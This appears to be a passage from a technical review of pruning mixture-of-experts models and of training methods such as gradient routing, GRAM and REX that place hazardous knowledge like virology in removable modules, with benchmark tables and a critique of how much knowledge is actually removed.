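When the researchers kept only some of the experts, EMO did far better than the baseline. It lost about one point with 25% of the experts and three with 12.5%. The table gives the scores by number of experts kept. The last column is for a model that trained in the ordinary way and then used document pools for an extra 50 billion tokens.

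| Experts kept | MMLU | MMLU after fine-tuning | GSM8K | GSM8K after fine-tuning | MMLU, pools added late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 12.0 | 27.8 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 41.7 | 11.7 | 27.5 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 40.1 | 12.2 | 28.3 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 37.3 | 6.9 | 23.3 | 32.1 |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the full model is only 17.8 points above chance. With 16 experts it keeps 14.9 of those points, or 84%, so the loss is larger than "three points" suggests. Fine-tuning on the task more than doubled the GSM8K score, and the 16-expert version then did as well as the full model. On MMLU, fine-tuning improved both versions by about the same amount, so the gap remained. The ordinary model still deteriorated sharply, even with fine-tuning.

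The late-pool model lost 3.5 points with 32 experts and 6.9 with 16, roughly half of what ordinary models lose. A short phase at the end of training can therefore produce some of the separation, and it would take much less compute than training a new model from scratch.

Choosing the experts takes very little data. The researchers ran the model on some examples of the task, averaged the router's probabilities, and kept the highest-ranked experts in each layer. One example was enough, although it included five solved questions as demonstrations for MMLU or eight for GSM8K. A more elaborate selection method gave about the same results. The choice of experts matters here, since performance with a random selection quickly fell to chance. In Michaud and colleagues' Llama experiment, a randomly pruned model caught up only after long recovery training, which the random selections from EMO did not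 receive.

In the 130-billion-token runs, Wang, Bhagia and Min also compared subsets of EMO with smaller models trained from scratch. The 32-expert subset matched or beat an ordinary 32-expert model. The eight-expert subset matched or beat a dense model of the same size, and its GSM8K score was nearly twice the dense model's. The models trained from scratch did better only on the "other" category of the subject exams, which mixes unrelated topics and which the researchers left out of their averages. They argue that a small group of experts should fail on a mixture if each group covers a limited range of subjects. This is plausible, but it also means that the subsets can't replace a small general model.

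A separate group confirmed EMO's main advantage in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026). They pruned EMO and the baseline to eight experts each, then distilled the full models into the pruned ones. Before distillation, the pruned EMO had a perplexity about 87 times lower than the pruned baseline. After distillation, it was still 3.6 points more accurate.

### Pruning experts from existing large models

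Much larger models can lose half their experts without any such preparation. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, pruned two DeepSeek models with 256 experts per layer. Their method, EASY-EP, runs the model on 25 examples from a domain and gives expert $i$ the score

$$I_i = \sum_t g_{i,t}\,\|e_{i,t}\|\,(1-\cos_t).$$

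Here $g_{i,t}$ is the weight the router gives the expert at token $t$, $\|e_{i,t}\|$ is the size of the expert's output, and $\cos_t$ measures how similar the residual stream is before and after the experts act. The last factor gives more weight to tokens that the experts change a lot. The table shows results when the examples came from the domain being tested.

| Model | Experts kept | Competition maths | Coding | Medical exam | Average of eight tests |
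|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 256 | 77.1 | 63.3 | 92.7 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 128 | 79.2 | 61.1 | 91.7 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 128 at random | 8.3 | 21.0 | 57.7 | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64 | 72.8 | 42.5 | 26.6 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 87.5 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64 | 53.1 | 28.0 | 84.6 | 49.2 |

With a quarter of its experts, R1 kept most of its mathematical ability but did very poorly on the medical exam. V3 lost only three points on the same exam, so medicine doesn't inherently need more experts. R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and Dong and colleagues suspect that removing experts damages this ability.

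Lasby and colleagues' method, REAP, instead scores each expert by averaging $g_{i,t}\|e_{i,t}\|$ over only the tokens on which the expert is active. Suppose one expert contributes 5 on 1% of tokens and another contributes 0.4 on half of them. Averaged over all tokens, they score 0.05 and 0.2, so the rarely used expert would be pruned first. REAP scores them 5 and 0.4, so it would prune the other expert first.

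They removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and from Kimi-K2, which has a trillion weights. Average coding scores fell only from 63.6 to 61.9 for Qwen3-Coder and from 63.1 to 62.4 for Kimi-K2. Other abilities declined more. Kimi-K2's score fell from 78.0 to 64.3 on multiple-choice questions and from 35.5 to 16.4 on tasks that require several rounds of tool use. The examples used to select experts were also critical. When they used general web text, coding scores collapsed, in some models to zero.

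Jha's results show the same trade-off in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With half the experts, the model scored about the same on one set of Python problems (89.6% against 89.0%), but its score on another fell from 77.2% to 72.8%. Perplexity rose by 2% on code and by 131% on general chat. The best way to choose experts depended on the model. In Gemma-4-26B, ranking experts by how much weight the router gave them beat REAP by 12.8 points, but in the Qwen model, performance collapsed when the same ranking was used to remove more experts.

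Jha also tried keeping the experts with the highest ratio of importance on code to importance on general text, which favors code-selective experts. The model got worse as Jha gave the ratio more weight. Coding evidently relies on general-purpose experts as well as specialists. Parts chosen for excision should be as selective as possible, so the same set would be a poor choice for extraction.

Expert pruning isn't always the best way to save memory. Jha found that storing all the weights at lower precision worked at least as well as pruning whenever memory allowed three or more bits per weight. Zhou and colleagues pruned neurons across all the experts instead of deleting whole experts. On one model, their method beat REAP by 2.9 points on average when both kept 75%.

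### Super experts

A few experts matter to every domain. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found three such experts among the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Disabling them raised perplexity from 8.7 to 59.9 and lowered the score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 88.0% to 1.4%, as the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Disabling three random experts had almost no effect, even when they came from the same layers. In DeepSeek-R1, disabling ten of 15,677 experts lowered the average score on five reasoning tests from 75.6 to 1.8. Perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, so measuring perplexity alone would have missed most of the damage.

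Like the super weights in ordinary models, super experts add very large values to the residual stream in early layers. The router sends them the first token of the text, and many attention heads then attend mostly to that token, apparently as a default when there is nothing useful to copy. Removing the super experts reduced attention to the first token by about 90%, which disrupted the heads' behaviour at every later position.

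Su and colleagues found the same super experts with every kind of text they used, and both before and after a model's later training. An engineer can therefore identify them once and protect them. Selection rules could otherwise miss them. A rule that counts how often each expert is active could rank them low, because they may run on few tokens, and a rule that compares domains would give them a ratio close to 1. This might explain some of the collapses under those rules, though the pruning studies didn't check which super experts had survived.

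### Knowledge outside the chosen experts

A subset of experts can work well for biology even if other experts also contain knowledge of biology. Dong and colleagues came closest to testing whether the other experts lack such knowledge, using DeepSeek-R1. For each of mathematics, science and code, they listed the 128 experts per layer that the router gave the most weight. They then deleted the experts that appeared on only one of the three lists.

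| Experts deleted | Maths | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Maths only | **67.3** | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | **59.1** | 61.1 |
| Code only | 78.7 | 71.7 | **55.7** |

Deleting a domain's experts mainly harmed that domain, which is good specificity for such large parts. But it did not remove the ability, since the model kept 83 to 88% of its score in that domain. The experts on more than one list, the shared expert and the attention heads remained, and any of them could support the ability.

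Keeping only the experts for one domain doesn't reliably remove a model's abilities in other domains either. After Dong and colleagues kept the best half of R1's experts for mathematics, the model still scored 46.4% on the medical exam, half its original score. It didn't score much higher with a random half of the experts (57.7%), so much of the loss may be general damage rather than the removal of medical knowledge.

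EMO might do better, since its experts divide more clearly by subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off groups associated with gambling or adult content in products for children, or restricting access to biomedical groups. They didn't test whether the rest of the model would lose those abilities, and it might keep them. They drew the pool sizes at random, and about half of all documents had pools of more than 67 experts, so biology texts could have trained many experts outside the small group that an engineer would select for biology. The early layers also show little division by subject, and every text trains the shared expert.

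The problem is worse in ordinary pretrained models because hazardous knowledge is already spread across their parameters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) notes this and proposes moving the knowledge into experts that can be removed.

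## Modules trained to hold one removable capability

In ordinary training, every document can change any weight that helps predict it, which is why knowledge of biology ends up in so many experts. A developer who knows in advance which capability must be removable can restrict these changes so that the capability forms in a part of the network that is easy to delete.

The usual baseline is data filtering, which removes the unwanted text before training a model from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best methods applied after training did. But each filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so a company that wants to offer a model with virology knowledge to vetted laboratories and one without it to everyone else would have to train two models. Filtering also needs accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering*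 (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, and using it means discarding over 8% of the training data.

### One training step

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, kept the unwanted text in the training data but let it update only chosen weights, which they later deleted.

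Suppose a network multiplies its input by a core weight of 0.4 and by a removable weight of 0.2, then adds the results. If the input and the correct output are both 1, the network's output of 0.6 is too low by 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, each weight that this example is allowed to update increases by 0.2.

| | Core weight | Removable weight | Output | Output without the removable weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
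| Before the step | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| After a step on ordinary text | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| After a step on labelled text | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both steps start from the same prediction and differ only in which weights they change. Deleting the removable weight after the labelled step gives an output of 0.4, the same as deleting it before the step, so the rest of the network has learned nothing from the example.

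In a real network, Cloud and colleagues apply this rule to the outputs of a few layers. If $a$ is an output and $m$ its mask, the layer passes on

$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\bar{a},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is a copy of $a$ that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. The sum always equals $a$, so the prediction doesn't change, but the gradient through this output is multiplied by $m$. With $m = 0$, the weights that produced the output learn nothing from the example through this path.

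Their largest test used a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it initially harmed general ability more than biology. The damage to biology was greater only after the model was briefly retrained on web text. Even after some retraining on biology, the loss on biology was 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens lowered the biology increase only to 0.17, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

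### Text without a label

Filtering fails when labels are missing, because any document the classifier misses trains the whole model. Gradient routing tolerates missing labels better, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to an effect they call absorption. In the example above, suppose labelled text has already raised the removable weight to 0.6. Unlabelled text of the same kind then gives an output of 1, so the error is zero and the core weight stays at 0.4.

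One gradient routing experiment routed only the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Another experiment tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a small model. When some of these stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. When all of them had labels, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

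Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce this damage with a variant called selective gradient masking. Blocking the gradient at a layer's output also changes what earlier layers learn, and it doesn't protect the weights that read that output. They therefore compute all gradients as usual and then set those of the protected weights to zero. The removable part consists of some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer, and there are three rules:

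| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | all | removable part only |
| Labelled as wanted | all except the removable part | all except the removable part |
| Unlabelled | all | all |

The rule for wanted text gives the rest of the network practice at working alone, as it will have to after the deletion.

One experiment tested how well the method copes with missing labels by training small models on English and Spanish stories and trying to remove Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights, compared with 100% by definition for filtering. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though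 all of these are tiny.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so they contained natural errors. Articles on other subjects could also include some biology. The removable part consisted of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer.

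They compared the result with two filtered models. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. At any given loss on general subjects, the masked model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. Its final loss on the neighbouring sciences was between theirs. It therefore learned some of the chemistry and medicine that the strict filter removed, but learned less biology from those articles than the weakly filtered model did.

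The masked model was slightly worse on general subjects than a model trained on everything, as if it had been trained with 5 or 6% less computation (the paper gives both figures). The filtered models were slightly better than that baseline because they were trained with the same amount of computation on data containing less biology.

Fine-tuning took as long to restore the masked model's lost biology knowledge as it did for the strictly filtered model, and slightly longer than for the weakly filtered one. It took seven times as long as for a model treated with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains a finished model to scramble its internal values on unwanted text. Part of the masked model's resistance may come from its weaker starting point. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss as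 the masked model, the later part of its recovery matched that of the weakly filtered model.

### GRAM: one module per capability

Selective gradient masking gives two versions of a model, with and without one body of knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted one training run to produce many versions. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small extra MLP to every layer for each capability that may have to go. If $E_1$ is the layer's ordinary MLP block and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the modules, the output for input $h$ is

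$$E_1(h) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i E_i(h),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router, since the label of the text decides which module runs during training. Everything outside the modules, including the attention heads, forms the core.

Each batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module. The module always learns from the batch, and the core learns from it with probability $p_{as}$. Lowering $p_{as}$ isolates virology better but gives the core fewer chances to learn from useful text. Each batch of general text runs through the core, and with probability $p_{cr}$ it also runs through a randomly chosen module, which learns from it too. This trains the core to work both with and without modules.

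Roland and colleagues report results as compute ratios. A compute ratio is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss as the model being tested. Bushnaq and colleagues used a similar measure for their decomposed model. Suppose the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps, reaching a loss of 2.63 on virology at step 6,000 and 2.50 at the end. A tested model with a virology loss of 2.63 then has a compute ratio of 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for everything kept and 0 for everything removed.

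The loss in this example is only 5% higher than the ordinary model's, so the ratio is useful for comparing methods but is weak evidence of whether a model could still help someone with virology.

Both probabilities involve trade-offs. In a small model trained on children's stories, raising $p_{as}$ from 0 to 1 improved the ratio for kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With $p_{cr}$ at 0, the ratio for general stories was 0.98 with all modules off and 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never run on general stories. With $p_{cr}$ at 1, the ratio with all modules off fell to 0.79, because the core had always trained with a module on and had come to depend on it. Moderate values avoided both problems.

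### Children's stories and dual-use science

The main story experiment used a model with 26 million parameters and stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with separate filtered models and with low-rank adapters trained one topic at a time on top of a model trained only on the general stories. They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text. The table gives the compute ratios.

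| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The differences between GRAM and filtering are within the margin of error. Neither scores close to 0 on removed topics, since a model that has never read a story about aliens can still predict most of the words in one. The adapters seem to remove more, but the model with adapters was also worse at general stories, which would lower its score on every topic. MaxEnt removed the least, and fine-tuning reversed nearly all of that removal.

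In the more realistic test, models with 800 million parameters were trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. The Lisp code represented a specialised codebase. Each module was a tenth as wide as the ordinary MLP block.

GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text, kept domains and removed domains, and it resisted recovery by fine-tuning about as well. Fine-tuning again undid most of MaxEnt's effect. The comparison on kept domains isn't quite fair, because GRAM sampled the four special domains at three or four times their share of the data. The match on removed domains is more surprising, because $p_{as}$ was 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the virology batches. Absorption may explain this too, if the module had already learned most of what could be learned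 from those batches.

Filtering needs five training runs to produce five versions of the model, one with no special domain and four with one special domain each. GRAM needs only one run. Adapters reduce training just as much and did about as well as GRAM in this test, so the case for GRAM over adapters depends on two further experiments.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a test in which several modules were switched on at once. Virology performance was the same with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, although no more than one had been on at a time during training. Adapters generally performed worse when combined. The paper also notes that four modules allow 16 combinations, and that data filtering would need a separate training run for each.

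The other experiment hid the labels of half the training data from a model with 400 million parameters. GRAM kept all its modules on for the unlabelled text, while filtering and adapters treated that text as general. The ratio for removed domains was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both filtering and adapters. General performance was slightly lower with GRAM, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Roland and colleagues had to shrink the modules to about an eighth of their usual width to get this result.

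Roland and colleagues hid the labels at random, however. A real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of document, and a module trained without any labelled examples of some kind may not absorb the unlabelled ones. They list such errors as an open question.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the four-domain experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training data for larger models. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, compute ratios for removed domains fell, both before and after attempted recovery. This is probably because a small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning general English, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned general English, so more of its further progress depends on learning virology.

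The trend is only partly reassuring, because each ratio compares a model with an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones. The recovery test also used the same amount of data at every size, so it was a weaker test for larger models, relative to their original training.

GRAM's unexpectedly good result on the kept domain at 5 billion parameters seems to be an artefact. In the smaller GRAM runs, the training code added up gradients from several batches before each update, and general text leaked into the modules' share. Sampling the special domains more often made up for this. The largest run did not have this leak but kept the extra sampling. Each of the two largest sizes also had only one run.

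All these results measure how well a model predicts text. Nobody has tested how GRAM interacts with instruction tuning, which could weaken the separation. Anthropic says it hasn't used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

GRAM has to start before pretraining, but most developers already have a trained model. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, have applied gradient routing to the fine-tuning of existing models with up to 32 billion parameters, in order to remove unwanted behaviour learned during that fine-tuning. For knowledge that a model already has, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* tests its proposal of removable experts on three mixture-of-experts models. The method, called REX, has five steps:

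1. In each layer, find the eight experts whose use rises most on hazardous text compared with general text. An expert that runs on 12% of hazardous tokens and 3% of general ones scores 9 points, while one that runs on 20% of both scores zero.
2. Add a copy of each of these experts and weaken the original.
3. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, general text runs without them and updates only the old ones, and extra loss terms teach the router to keep the two kinds of text apart.
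4. Delete the new experts.
5. Apply a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge. Guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Cleanup alone, without REX | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
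| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |

Deleting the experts removed only 16 to 35% of the original accuracy above chance. The deletion targeted the right parts, since deleting equally many random experts from Intern-S2 had almost no effect. But most of the knowledge remained in the old experts or in weights that the relocation never trained, such as the attention heads. The cleanup accounts for most of the final drop.

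According to the paper's abstract, excision lowers Qwen3.5's accuracy on WMDP-Bio by 48.4 points and its score on MMLU, the general exam, by less than three. Both figures compare the cleaned model with and without the new experts. It scores 80.8% on WMDP-Bio with them and 32.4% without them. Compared with the original model, the final one lost 50.8 points on WMDP-Bio and 5.2 on MMLU. The 48.4-point gap doesn't prove that the experts hold all the missing knowledge. Before the cleanup, the same model scored 62.9% without them, so putting them back may partly restore access to knowledge that the cleanup had only suppressed.

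The last row of the table supports this suspicion. After ordinary fine-tuning on instructions with the life sciences removed, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to their levels after deletion alone. The fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but not the effect of the deletion. That effect is still useful, because models that had received only the cleanup climbed back to between 71.5% and 81.0%.

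The paper highlights a better result, in which Qwen3.5 rose only to 42.8%, Intern-S2 to 55.0% and Gemma 4 to 41.3%. The researchers reattached the new experts, fine-tuned the whole model, and then deleted the experts again, which removed much of the relearned biology. A developer can do this before releasing a model. Someone who downloads the released version doesn't have the experts to reattach, so the last row of the table is more relevant for open models.

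### Knowledge that a module can't contain

Removing hazardous biology with REX also damaged ordinary biology. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the fall in the score. On these subjects, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after deletion and cleanup, compared with 85.8% after cleanup alone. On all other subjects, the two versions differed by only a point. Filtering has the same problem, since removing biology articles from Wikipedia also made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others that overlap with it, and hope only that routing can reduce this harm.

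Developers also have to name each capability in advance and collect text that represents it. GRAM can handle a fairly long list. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable story topics from 4 to 20, the ratio stayed near 0.9 for kept topics and was between 0.65 and 0.74 for removed ones. But if developers discover only after training that a capability is dangerous, it's already in the core, and they have to train again or try something like REX. And a skill that combines several harmless subjects may have no text of its own to label.

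A model can regain knowledge even after a clean deletion. A user can put the missing information in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. A sufficiently capable model might also use the general science it still has to work out some of the missing knowledge. In an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' method, one commenter argued that removal would still help, because rebuilding the knowledge takes extra computation and the developer can watch for users who supply large amounts of virology. Once the weights are public, however, users can run the model themselves, where the developer can't monitor them.
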